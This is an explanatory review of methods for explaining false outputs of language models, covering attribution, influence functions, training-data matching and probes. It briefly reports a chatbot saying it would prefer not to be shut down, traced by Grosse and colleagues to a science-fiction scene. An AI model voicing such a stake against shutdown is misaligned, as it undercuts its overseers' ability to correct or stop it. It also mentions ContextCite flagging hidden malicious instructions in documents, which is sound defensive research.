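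Experiments with people are slow, so researchers often use a language model as the predictor. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a separate predictor on each type of explanation, plus one without any, and compares them on the same test questions. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such predictors can bypass the explanation, in which case the score would measure the predictor's own ability. Results can also depend on the predictor. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), the same explanations helped weak predictors and misled strong ones. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* also mentions earlier work on generated text in which explanations helped more on tasks that require skill than on tasks that require knowledge. Explanations may therefore help less with errors like the birthday, which are failures of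 knowledge.

Different measures can give conflicting results for the same explanation. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness metrics to written explanations of answers to commonsense questions. The metrics disagreed on an average of 48% of cases across four models, about as often as two coin tosses would. A claim that an explanation is "faithful" is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the metric used.

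### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

An explanation can look convincing even when there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had run so many statistical comparisons that some succeeded by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that research on neural networks has the same problem.

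*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) used untrained networks with random weights as a control, comparing their heat maps with those from trained image classifiers of the same design. Looking at a heat map is a poor way to judge it, since the paper also showed that a simple edge detector, which uses neither the model nor its training data, produces pictures that look much like heat maps.

Automatic measures of interpretability can be unreliable for newer methods such as sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into components that researchers can try to label with a concept. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that in many settings, components from language models with random weights scored about as well on these measures as those from trained models.

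Méloux and colleagues propose a statistical test. A researcher applies the method to the trained network, then to B copies with random weights, and computes

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 7 of 100 random copies match the trained network, p = 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. Twenty copies are enough to get below that threshold if none of them matches.

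They tried the test on probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. One set of probes predicted whether a movie review was positive from the activations of BERT, an older language model. At every layer, the probes did far better than guessing, which many papers would report as evidence that BERT represents sentiment. But none did significantly better than probes on copies of BERT with random weights. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn which activations accompany "awful" even if the network was never trained.

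Other findings held up in part. Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT than on its random copies only in the middle layers. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Adding random layers reduced this to 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the last layers the gap between trained and random was far too large to be chance. The model had learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

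Passing this test is, in the paper's words, "a very low bar". A pass shows that a finding depends on what the network learned, not that the explanation is correct.

### When several explanations fit

According to Méloux and colleagues, many of these failures arise because the evidence often fits more than one explanation. Their smallest example is a network with an input X that is either 0 or 1. Components A and B both copy X, and the output is 1 if either is 1. A researcher looking for the circuit responsible switches off B and finds that the output still always equals X, so A seems to be the whole explanation. Switching off A instead makes B seem to be the whole explanation.

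A and B are equally simple, so preferring the simplest explanation does not help, but a different intervention does. When X is 0, the researcher forces A to 1, and the output becomes 1. If B were the whole circuit, the output would have stayed at 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way, so only the circuit containing both components fits all the results.

Deletion tests on prompts face the same difficulty. If an article gives the month in both its headline and its first sentence, deleting either mention may leave the answer unchanged, so each will look unimportant. Deleting both would reveal their role, but only if a researcher thinks to try it. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between candidate explanations. This is one reason to be cautious about claims that the neurons responsible for hallucination have been found.

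Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the model. Researchers would state which questions the stand-in should answer, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. If several explanations do equally well, researchers should report all of them, not just the first one their software found. Someone who believes that a network runs one true algorithm could object that this gives up on finding it. Méloux and colleagues reply that such a person also needs evidence that singles out one candidate, which current methods seldom provide.

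### Should a test check whether the output is true?

None of these measures depends on whether the model's output is true. Method A's comprehensiveness of 0.50 for "May" depends only on the model's probabilities, not on the council's actual vote. Petsiuk and colleagues deliberately sought the cause of a decision "irrespective of whether the decision is right or wrong". Huang and Chan likewise distinguish their test from tools that check facts or compare an answer with its sources.

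Faithfulness is rightly scored without regard to whether the answer is true, because a measure that penalised explanations of false answers would be useless for investigating errors. But users may take a high faithfulness score as a reason to believe the answer, so the answer's truth needs a separate check.

Researchers should still consider whether outputs are true when they choose test cases and report results. If 95 of 100 test outputs are true, a method could fail on all five false ones and still have a high average score. The tests described here have no separate scores for true and false outputs, so a good result on them does not show that a method can explain false ones.

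## Can a false statement be explained by the words of the prompt?

A user who finds an unsupported figure of £240,000 in a summary of the Mill Lane article would naturally look for its cause in the article. Feature attribution automates that search by scoring each part of a model's input for its contribution to the output. Researchers designed the best-known methods, LIME (2016), SHAP (2017) and Integrated Gradients (2017), to explain single predictions, and the methods are easiest to understand when applied to a classifier.

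### How attribution works on a classifier

Leave-one-out, the simplest method, deletes one part of the input at a time and takes the fall in probability as that part's score. Suppose a classifier that decides whether news items are about closures gives the Mill Lane article a probability of 0.80, and only the headline and the first sentence mention the closure. Deleting either mention leaves the probability at 0.80, but deleting both lowers it to 0.10. Leave-one-out would therefore score both mentions at zero. Deletion tests have the same problem with repeated information.

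Shapley values avoid this problem. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The parts of the text join an empty page one by one, in every possible order, and each part's score is the average increase it brings:

score of part i = average over all orders of [f(parts before i, plus i) − f(parts before i)]

The headline raises the probability by 0.70 in the half of the orders where it comes before the first sentence, and adds nothing in the other half. Its score is therefore 0.35. The first sentence gets the same score, so the two add up to the full 0.70. The drawback is the number of model runs required, since an article of 20 sentences has over a million possible subsets. SHAP is a family of methods that mostly approximate these scores with fewer runs.

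LIME makes copies of the text with random parts missing, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a linear formula to the results:

f(z) ≈ b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

Here zᵢ is 1 if the copy contains part i and 0 if not, and the fitted weight wᵢ is the part's score. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. If all four combinations of headline and first sentence counted equally, LIME would also give both parts a score of 0.35. But the copy without either is the furthest from the original, so it counts for less and both scores shrink. Two reasonable methods can therefore give different scores for the same model and text.

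Integrated Gradients uses the model's internals instead of altered copies. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one input number changes slightly. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x⁰, often all zeros, to the real input x:

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x⁰ + α(x − x⁰))/∂xᵢ dα

Take f = x₁ × x₂ with x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, which rises from 0 to 3 along the line and averages 1.5, so A₁ = 2 × 1.5 = 3. Similarly, A₂ = 3 × 1 = 3. The scores sum to 6, which is exactly the output. Using only the gradients at the real input would have given 6 + 6 = 12. This property, called completeness, holds for any sufficiently smooth function:

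A₁ + A₂ + … = f(x) − f(x⁰)

Completeness lets readers interpret the scores as shares of a result. In a language model, the inputs are the numbers in the tokens' embeddings, and a token's score is the sum of the scores for its numbers.

### When the answer becomes part of the input

A classifier's inputs are fixed, but each token a generative model writes becomes an input to its next prediction. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that attribution scores have no fixed meaning in this setting until someone states the question they should answer. When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", but someone asking where the meaning of "noir" came from needs the answer "black".

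Nguyen proposes stating five things, which together form an "Attribution Contract". For the library summary they might be:

| Element | Choice for "£240,000" |
|---|---|
| The model score to explain | The log probability of the figure's tokens |
| What stays fixed | The summary up to that point |
| The output to explain | "£240,000" |
| The generation process | One token at a time, left to right |
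| The features that can receive credit | The words of the article |

Changing one setting of an attribution method can change the question it answers. *Local next-token attribution* explains a single token and can give credit to both the prompt and the prefix. *Prompt-conditioned attribution* explains the same token but gives credit only to the prompt. The prefix stays in the model's input to keep the sentence intact, but receives no score. *Span-level prompt attribution* explains a longer stretch of text by adding up its tokens' log probabilities, and again gives credit only to the prompt. Diffusion language models refine a whole text over many rounds, so they need further settings, because one can also ask in which round the model settled on a particular word.

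Nguyen's "self-attribution fallacy" is the mistake of reading a local next-token attribution as if it showed the influence of the prompt. Suppose a developer runs Integrated Gradients on "£240,000" in a model's summary of an article, and both the article and the unfinished summary can receive credit. Most of the credit goes to "repairs estimated at £" and little to the article, because the scores only show which tokens helped to predict the next one, and almost any model would predict a number after "estimated at £". The developer would commit the fallacy by concluding that the article had nothing to do with the figure. If only the article could receive credit, "costly" might receive most of it, which would suggest that the model turned a vague cost into a precise one. The developer's conclusion affects whether they change how the model generates text or reword a passage of the article.

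The summary departed from the article when the model wrote "estimated at", before it reached the number. An attribution for "£240,000" alone holds those words fixed as part of the prefix, so it doesn't explain the departure. It would be better to explain the whole phrase "estimated at £240,000" and hold fixed only the words before it.

When an explanation credits the prefix, that may still be a useful warning sign of hallucination. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) separates words that carry content from "linking" words such as "the" and "which". In its heat maps, linking words rely more on earlier words in the same sentence, while content words also depend on distant parts of the context. Hallucinated content shows the same pattern as linking words. A cost that depends on "estimated at £" and hardly at all on the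 article would fit this pattern.

### How much the choice of question matters

Nguyen tested these distinctions on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, with 120 questions from a public question-answering dataset and answers of up to 16 tokens. Under local next-token attribution with Integrated Gradients, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the credit, the question 25%, and the system prompt, which holds standing instructions, 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens that users never see, much of it to a marker at the start of the text that has no content.

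Making the prefix ineligible for attribution also changed the ranking of the prompt's words. The new ranking correlated at 0.63 with the old one, and only a little over half of the top five tokens stayed the same. Computing a local attribution and ignoring the prefix therefore does not produce a prompt-conditioned attribution.

Even the choice between probability, log probability and logit (the raw score from which the model computes a probability) greatly changed the attributions for the prompt. All three rank the possible next tokens in the same order, but their attributions had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62 with one another.

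Completeness failed badly. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the real input, the router switches experts, which causes jumps in the output that the gradient does not capture. On 60 questions, Nguyen measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output. The median gap was 56% of the change when the integral was approximated with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen kept the experts fixed at those chosen for the real input, the gap was 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. Switching experts was therefore the main cause of the failure, but not the only one.

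These incomplete scores still ranked tokens fairly well. In deletion tests, removing tokens in order of score had more effect than removing them in random order for 91% of the target tokens. The figure for insertion tests was 78%. The completeness gap was only weakly related to success in either test, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.22. Rejecting scores because they were incomplete would therefore have discarded many useful rankings, but the scores can't be read as percentages of a cause.

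All these results come from one attribution method and mostly from one small model. The answers were also short, and in a long summary the prefix is much longer, so its share of the credit could well exceed 29%.

### Following influence through the prefix

Simply excluding the prefix discards something real, because the prompt may have shaped the prefix, which then shaped the false claim. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, recover this indirect influence with a method called CAGE. They score how much each generated token depends on every earlier token, set negative scores to zero and scale the rest to sum to 1. They then pass any credit that went to generated tokens back to whatever those tokens depended on, until all of it reaches the prompt. If A is the table of direct scores and I is the identity matrix, the total influence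 is

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

Suppose "£240,000" depends 80% on the generated word "estimated" and 20% on the article's word "roof", while "estimated" depends 90% on the article's "costly" and 10% on "roof". If we counted only direct influence, "roof" would be the only relevant word in the article. CAGE also counts influence that passes through "estimated", so it gives "costly" 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% and "roof" 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%.

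Walker and Ewetz combined CAGE with five existing attribution methods and applied them to versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were repeating facts from a list, solving maths word problems and answering multi-step questions. CAGE did better in all 80 main deletion-test comparisons, by an average of 16% on the maths problems and 11% on the other tasks. Another method for text generation, *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), adds information about how the gradients change, but it is slower, needs more memory and is less efficient on long texts.

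CAGE is risky to use on false output. Each token's scores must sum to 1, so all the credit for a statement goes to the prompt. CAGE would divide all the credit for "03-07" among the words of the birthday question, even if none of them had anything to do with July. Its test tasks all drew on information in the prompt, so they could not expose this problem.

### Comparing whole answers

Some methods, such as MExGen by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, need no access to the model's internals. MExGen splits a document into sentences, drops some of them, runs the model on what remains and compares the new answer with the original. After scoring every sentence, it splits only the most important ones into phrases or words and repeats the process. To reduce computation, its version of LIME uses around five or ten altered copies per unit of text, where ordinary LIME uses thousands in total, and its version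 of Shapley values drops only units near the one it is scoring.

In one illustration, a model reads a passage about Beyoncé and answers, "She was born and raised in Houston." When a shortened passage leads the model to write "She was born in Houston", the new answer gets a score of 0.4 for similarity to the original, while "Not in the context" gets 0.01. The 0.4 is low even though the shorter answer gives the same birthplace, which is a drawback of comparing whole answers. The similarity score for a false statement may likewise drop because the wording changed, even if the error remains.

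Monteiro Paes and colleagues deleted up to 20% of the tokens, starting with those ranked most important, and measured how much the output changed. MExGen's version of LIME beat PartitionSHAP, an existing method for text, in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. Its largest lead was on questions about short passages, where it scored 56.4 with Llama-3-8B against 38.5 for PartitionSHAP. The simpler leave-one-out method achieved most of that gain, scoring 54.9. MExGen also ranked the parts of news articles better than the models did when they were asked which parts had mattered, although DeepSeek-V3 came close on one dataset, scoring 13.5 against MExGen's 14.1.

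As in Nguyen's experiments, the choice of score affected the result. Rankings based on log probabilities correlated at only 0.43 to 0.58 with rankings based on text comparisons. None of the figures separates true outputs from false ones, and the team excluded summaries with obvious errors from its user study.

*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) extends SMILE, a variant of LIME, to generated text. gSMILE deletes or replaces words in a prompt and measures how far each new output is from the original, using the Wasserstein distance. This is the least total "movement" needed to turn one text's words into the other's, where words with similar meanings are close together. gSMILE then fits a linear formula, as LIME does, and shows its weights as a heat map. For the prompt "What is the meaning of life?", "meaning" and "life" score highest.

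The evidence for gSMILE is weaker than the names of its measures suggest. "Accuracy" is agreement with keywords that people considered important, so it measures plausibility. "Faithfulness" is the correlation between that agreement and the models' published benchmark scores, across only three models. The correlation is 0.994, but two of the models have identical agreement scores, so it depends almost entirely on the third. The correlation also provides no evidence that changing a highlighted word would change the output. The method was not very stable. When Dehghani and colleagues added one token to the end of each of ten prompts, the old and new sets of important words overlapped by 62% for GPT-3.5, 45% for Llama 3.1 and 44% for Claude 2.1.

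Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, ask a narrower question: which sentences of a supplied document led the model to make a particular statement? Their method works in three steps:

1. Make copies of the document, each with about half of the sentences missing at random.
2. For each copy, compute the probability p that the model would write the same statement after the same preceding words.
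3. Fit a linear formula that predicts log(p/(1 − p)) from which sentences are present. The weights are the sentences' scores.

A statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so the fit uses LASSO, a kind of regression that sets most weights to zero. In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Thirty-two copies were enough to show that the answer depended mainly on two of those sentences.

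Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with methods based on attention, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out. It matched or beat all of them on three datasets and two models. Adding up attention weights worked almost as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini, so a method that works on one model may not work on another. A follow-up, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), nevertheless bases attribution on attention.

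### Misread passages and missing knowledge

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish "contributive" attribution, which looks for the causes of a statement, from "corroborative" attribution, which looks for evidence that supports it. Most systems that add citations to a model's answers are meant to be corroborative. The two kinds can give completely different results for a false statement. If the article reads "the council voted in May to close the library in June", and the model answers that the library will close in May, no sentence supports the answer, so corroborative attribution finds nothing. Contributive attribution should identify the sentence that the model misread, and a reader could then quickly see the mistake.

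Some experiments support this. Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B to judge whether its own answers to 1,000 questions from each of two datasets were correct. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones substantially better when it saw only the sentences ContextCite scored highest than when it saw the whole document. ContextCite also ranked malicious instructions hidden in a document as the most influential passage more than 95% of the time.

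*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) reports a similar result for models that answer questions about images. When such a model falsely reports an object, the paper's attribution method finds the part of the picture responsible, and removing a small area eliminates the error. Like attribution methods in general, it can locate the cause of an error but does not detect the error, so somebody must first identify the claim as false.

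In the birthday example, the prompt contained no passage for the model to misread. If a user had supplied an unrelated article with the question, ContextCite should have scored the article's sentences near zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues intend such scores to show that the statement came from what the model learned in training. That is useful to know, but true statements that the model has memorised also come from training. *TPA* (2025), which divides each token's probability among seven sources, reports that heavy reliance on learned knowledge need not mean hallucination.

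A low score means only that the model's answer did not depend on the document, which may still contain that answer. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) describes a model that names Paris as the capital of France whether the accompanying document supports this or is irrelevant. Deleting the supporting document would not change the answer, so a method that relies on deletion would give that document a low score.

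One could instead score the words of the birthday question. Replacing "birthday" with "dissertation" would change the subject of the answer, and replacing the name might change which dates are likely. But both words would matter just as much if the model had memorised Kalai's real birthday, because retrieving the date would depend on them. The attributions for a correct memory and a blind guess could therefore look much the same. Telling them apart requires information about what the model has learned, which the prompt does not contain.

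### Can the wording of a question cause a guess?

A defender of attribution could reply that a prompt can cause a guess even if it doesn't contain the false date. An instruction to "just respond with DD-MM" leaves the model little room to express doubt, and a differently worded question might have led it to answer "I don't know".

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* offers a way to test this. The method replaces one word at a time with others of similar meaning and samples many answers to each version of the prompt. It then checks whether these answers differ from the original ones by more than the original ones differ from one another. In one example, a request for legal advice, the answers depend on a person's name, which should be irrelevant. In the birthday example, counting the dates and refusals for each version of the prompt could show which words make a date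 more likely. If "just respond" did, that would explain why the model gave a date instead of refusing, and it would suggest a better prompt.

Attribution methods score only the words that are present in the prompt, but adding words, such as a penalty for wrong answers, may reduce guessing the most. And if deleting the words "If you know" made no difference, they would get a score of zero, even though their lack of effect is what needs explaining.

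The reply is strongest when the question itself contains something false. Suppose a council chose June for a closure, but a user asks, "Why did the council choose August for the closure?" and the model answers that the council chose August to avoid disrupting schools. Attribution can correctly trace "August" to the user's question, just as it can trace an error to a misread article. It can also show that the word "Why" led the model to give a reason. But the question doesn't mention schools, so that part of the answer must have come from what the model learned in training.

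## Can a false statement be traced to the training data?

If the prompt doesn't explain a false detail, there are two ways to search the training data for its source. Influence estimation calculates how the output would change if a given document were removed from the training data or given more weight. The result is approximate and takes a lot of computation. Text matching finds training passages that share wording with the output. It is fast and exact, but shared wording doesn't prove that a passage affected the model.

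### Estimating a document's influence

Influence functions, a technique from 1970s statistics, estimate what retraining without a document would do, using only the finished model.

Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss L over N documents. (The loss on a text is low when the model gives the text a high probability.) Suppose one document z now counts for slightly more. The best weights shift a little, and so does any quantity f that depends on them, such as the log probability of "03-07". The influence of z is the rate of that change:

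influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The gradient ∇L(z, θ) shows how each weight affects the loss on document z, so training on z moves the weights in the direction of the negative gradient. The gradient ∇f shows how each weight affects the output's log probability. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average loss rises when the weights move. A document therefore has a large influence if it moves the weights in a direction that makes the output more likely but raises the average loss only slightly. Multiplying the influence by 1/N estimates the effect of adding the document once, and multiplying it by −1/N estimates the effect of removing it.

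Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and its loss on a number z is (θ − z)²/2. The best θ is then the average of the training numbers. If ten numbers average 5 and the new number is 16, the gradient is 5 − 16 = −11 and H is 1. With f = θ, the influence is 11 and the predicted change is 11/10 = 1.1. The true new average is 66/11 = 6, a change of 1. The estimate is slightly off because the formula is a linear approximation around the current weight.

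Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. For the largest model, H would have 52 billion rows and columns, so they approximated it with EK-FAC, which treats the model's layers as independent and builds each layer's part of H from two much smaller matrices. They also left out the attention layers and searched only a fraction of the training text.

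More fundamentally, the formula assumes that training has reached a single best set of weights, which rarely happens in a large network. Grosse and colleagues accept that the scores match the results of actual retraining poorly. The scores instead approximate the effect of nudging the finished model towards a document while keeping its weights and outputs close to where they were. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests, partly because a change in weights need not produce a matching change in behaviour.

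Newer methods try to avoid some of the computation. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) creates two versions of the model, one by gradient ascent and one by gradient descent, and compares their losses on the training data. It reports strong agreement with models retrained from scratch.

### Influential documents often do not state the fact

One might expect the most influential document for "Paris is the capital of France" to be one that says so. Often it isn't.

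Grosse and colleagues examined a chatbot's statement that it would prefer not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training passages merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-weight model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Influence was usually spread over many passages. It fell almost to zero when the key phrases appeared in reverse order, so a page that put a date before a person's name would hardly affect a prompt that gives the name and asks for the date.

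In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) measured how the training passages that influence a model's answer differ from those that state it. They searched all 365 million passages used to train a model with 8 billion weights. They compared their influence method, TrackStar, with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with a query. To measure a passage's effect, they trained the finished model on it for one more step and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer.

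| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that support the fact, but TrackStar's passages had more effect on the model's predictions. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, those labelled as stating the fact raised its probability by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose. However, taking one extra step on a passage at the end of training only approximates the effect of removing it from the start. A model that has already learned a fact may gain little from seeing it stated again.

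Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ranked 5 million training documents for 40 factual questions, half of which the model had answered wrongly. The answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of the questions with a 7-billion-parameter model and 30% with a 35-billion-parameter model. These documents were a sample of the training data, so the most important documents may have been missing.

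*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct check because it retrained models. It trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without the sentences that named both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, and without many of the sentences that named only one. It kept the 261 facts that only the first model had learned. The removed sentences should have been responsible for these facts, but at most 26% of the ten sentences each method ranked highest named both parts. On a second corpus, with 52 such facts, the maximum was 35%. With one method, 66% of the top Wikipedia sentences named only one part, and some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23."

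Sindlinger and colleagues got these rankings by subtracting each sentence's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the right one. This is a sensible way to build a foil into the score, but it requires someone to know the right answer. They also trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the facts that the second model failed to learn.

### Searching for the same words

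OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is the best-known text-matching system. It works with Ai2's OLMo models, whose training data is public. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a search through 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens:

1. Find the longest stretches of the model's response that appear word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the most distinctive ones, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. To score a stretch, the software multiplies together how common each of its tokens is, so long stretches and rare words score lowest and stay in.
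3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and rank the documents by the words they share with the prompt and response.

An index makes the search fast. It lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow, so the software can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. Tracing a typical response of 458 tokens took about 4.5 seconds.

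Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matches as causes of the output or as evidence for it. A match can be irrelevant. GPT-4o rated the first document shown for each response and judged 63% to be on the right topic. The search can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in copied code breaks a long match into short, common pieces, and the true source then no longer ranks first. Adam Kalai's birthday would cause both problems. A page giving the date as "3 July" would not match "03-07", and "03-07" must appear in many documents unrelated to him.

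### Falsehoods that have a source

Text matching is most useful when a model repeats its training data. Ai2's 13-billion-weight OLMo 2 model gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining data stopped in December 2022. Liu (2025) reports in *Going beyond open data* that OLMoTrace found post-training examples containing the August date. Ai2 then removed statements about cutoff dates from the data for its 32-billion-weight model. Liu says only that the 13-billion-weight model "may have learned" the date from those examples. Retraining it without them would test this directly.

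A model can produce a false output by reusing correct training text where it doesn't apply. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) collected the names of software packages that models had told programmers to use but that the official Python index did not list. Of 73 such names from an OLMo model, 28 appeared in its training data. Across eight models the share ranged from 38% to 72%, though for the other seven the researchers had to search a public corpus that might resemble the real training data. In the text where they appeared, some names correctly referred to a file inside someone's own project, and others to packages that had since been withdrawn.

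An unsupported detail can also come from training examples that never mention it. *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (2022) began with 20 news summaries in which a model had added people who were not in the article. Researchers corrected the summaries by hand, then looked for training examples that made the faulty versions more likely relative to the corrected ones. Removing those examples and retraining cut this type of error by 30% to 70%. Because the researchers changed the data and saw the errors fall, this is better causal evidence than a match or a score alone. The £240,000 in the library summary could similarly have come from training on enough summaries with figures that their articles lacked, even if no training document mentioned Mill Lane.

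### Invented details and missing data

An influence method scores every training document, so some document always ranks highest, even when the output is a pure guess. For the output "03-07", the highest-ranked documents would probably include other people's birthdays, events in early July and pages about other people called Adam.

Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they traced 1,592 wrong answers. Only 28.5% had a supporting passage among the ten most influential, and many of those answers were in fact acceptable. For example, the model gave Ricky Gervais's occupation as "actor", where the answer key had "comedian". Most of the influential passages were partial matches, which suggests that the model was guessing from fragments. The model can also produce correct answers this way. It correctly gave Addis Ababa as the place where a man named Alemayehu Shumye died, but the most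 influential passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California.

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, offer a way to tell some of these cases apart. They measure how strongly a fragment of a prompt is associated with an answer:

association = log [ p(answer appears, given the fragment) / p(answer appears) ]

Sometimes a model gives a false answer because it has learned a strong but wrong association with part of the prompt. When asked to summarise a paper from its web link alone, GPT-4o wrongly named a famous paper on the optimisation method Adam, and it still did so when random words replaced the rest of the prompt. In an OLMo model, the rate at which prompt fragments reproduced a false answer correlated at 0.72 with how often the fragment and the answer occurred together in the training documents. Such an error has a statistical source in the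 training data, even if no document states the falsehood. In other cases, such as the birthday example, neither the right answer nor the wrong one is strongly associated with anything in the prompt, and the output depends on random sampling.

When a model guesses a date, influence scores describe how the training data led it to spread its guesses over the calendar, rather than identify a source for the one it chose. Suppose 10 million dates in the training text together give "03-07" a probability of 0.3%. Removing any one of them would leave the probability at 0.3%. A list of influential examples for "15-06" would look just as convincing, but with June dates instead of July dates.

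The more informative explanation is that a document was missing from the training data. Influence functions can express this because the formula also accepts documents the model was never trained on. One could take the sentence "Adam Kalai was born on …", completed with the true date, and estimate how much training on it would have raised the probability of the right answer. But the formula is reliable only for small changes, and one sentence might not have been enough for the model to learn the date. *NanoKnow* (2026) found that a small model was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared in more than 50 training documents as on those whose answers appeared in one to five. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that adding relevant documents helps a model learn a fact but doesn't guarantee that it will.

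It is also hard to show that a fact is missing from the training data. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed every Persian sentence that named both parts of a fact, but the model still gave many of the facts correctly in Persian, probably because other sentences in the same documents conveyed the connection. In Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy on facts covered by the corpus only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

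A wrong answer doesn't imply that the right one was missing from the training data. Ravichander and colleagues found that models often gave the wrong college for a US senator even though the right one was in the corpus they searched. For imaginary meetings between historical figures, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so there was little for the models to repeat. Researchers therefore have to search the data before concluding that a model never saw a fact. Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such gaps are by counting facts that appear only once, but this count can't show that a particular fact is missing.

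Even a real gap in the training data does not explain why the model failed to say "I don't know". Grosse et al. and Ruis et al. ranked only pretraining documents, so their results cannot show what post-training contributed to that failure.

### Most training data is not public

DeepSeek has not published DeepSeek-V3's training text, so outsiders cannot check whether Kalai's birthday was in it. The same is true of most leading models, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their developers could run these searches themselves, and text matching would need little enough computing power for routine use. Influence estimation is harder to scale. TrackStar's index took up 87 terabytes for 365 million passages, and OLMo's training data has nearly nine times as many documents.

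Outsiders can search public web collections instead, as Ravichander and colleagues did for the Llama and GPT models. A match shows that a falsehood was in circulation, but not that the model's training data included it. Finding no match is even weaker evidence, because the model may have learned the claim from a book, a licensed archive or a post-training example that the public collection lacks.

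## What inside a model produces a false answer instead of "I don't know"?

A gap in the training data may explain why DeepSeek-V3 could not give Adam Kalai's real birthday, but it does not explain why the model gave a date when the prompt asked for one only "if you know". To explain that, researchers have to examine what the model computes between reading the prompt and producing the first token of its answer. Researchers did this in the experiments below on other models, mostly small ones with freely downloadable weights.

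Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a few dozen layers. Each token has a long list of activations, called the residual stream, that passes from layer to layer. Two kinds of component read this stream and add to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Feed-forward blocks, or MLPs, contain thousands of neurons each and work on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into a logit, or raw score, for every possible next token. Because each component adds its output to the stream, researchers can estimate how much it contributed to a logit.

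### Reading truth from activations

A probe is the cheapest way to look for a sign of falsehood. Researchers take statements labelled true or false, run them through the model and record the activations x at one layer, often at the last token. They then choose weights w and a constant b so that

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

fits the labels as well as possible, and test the probe on statements it has not seen. In a made-up case with two activations, 0.9 and 0.2, weights of 3 and −2 and b = −1, the sum is 2.7 − 0.4 − 1 = 1.3, and the probe gives the statement a 79% chance of being true. The language model itself does not change.

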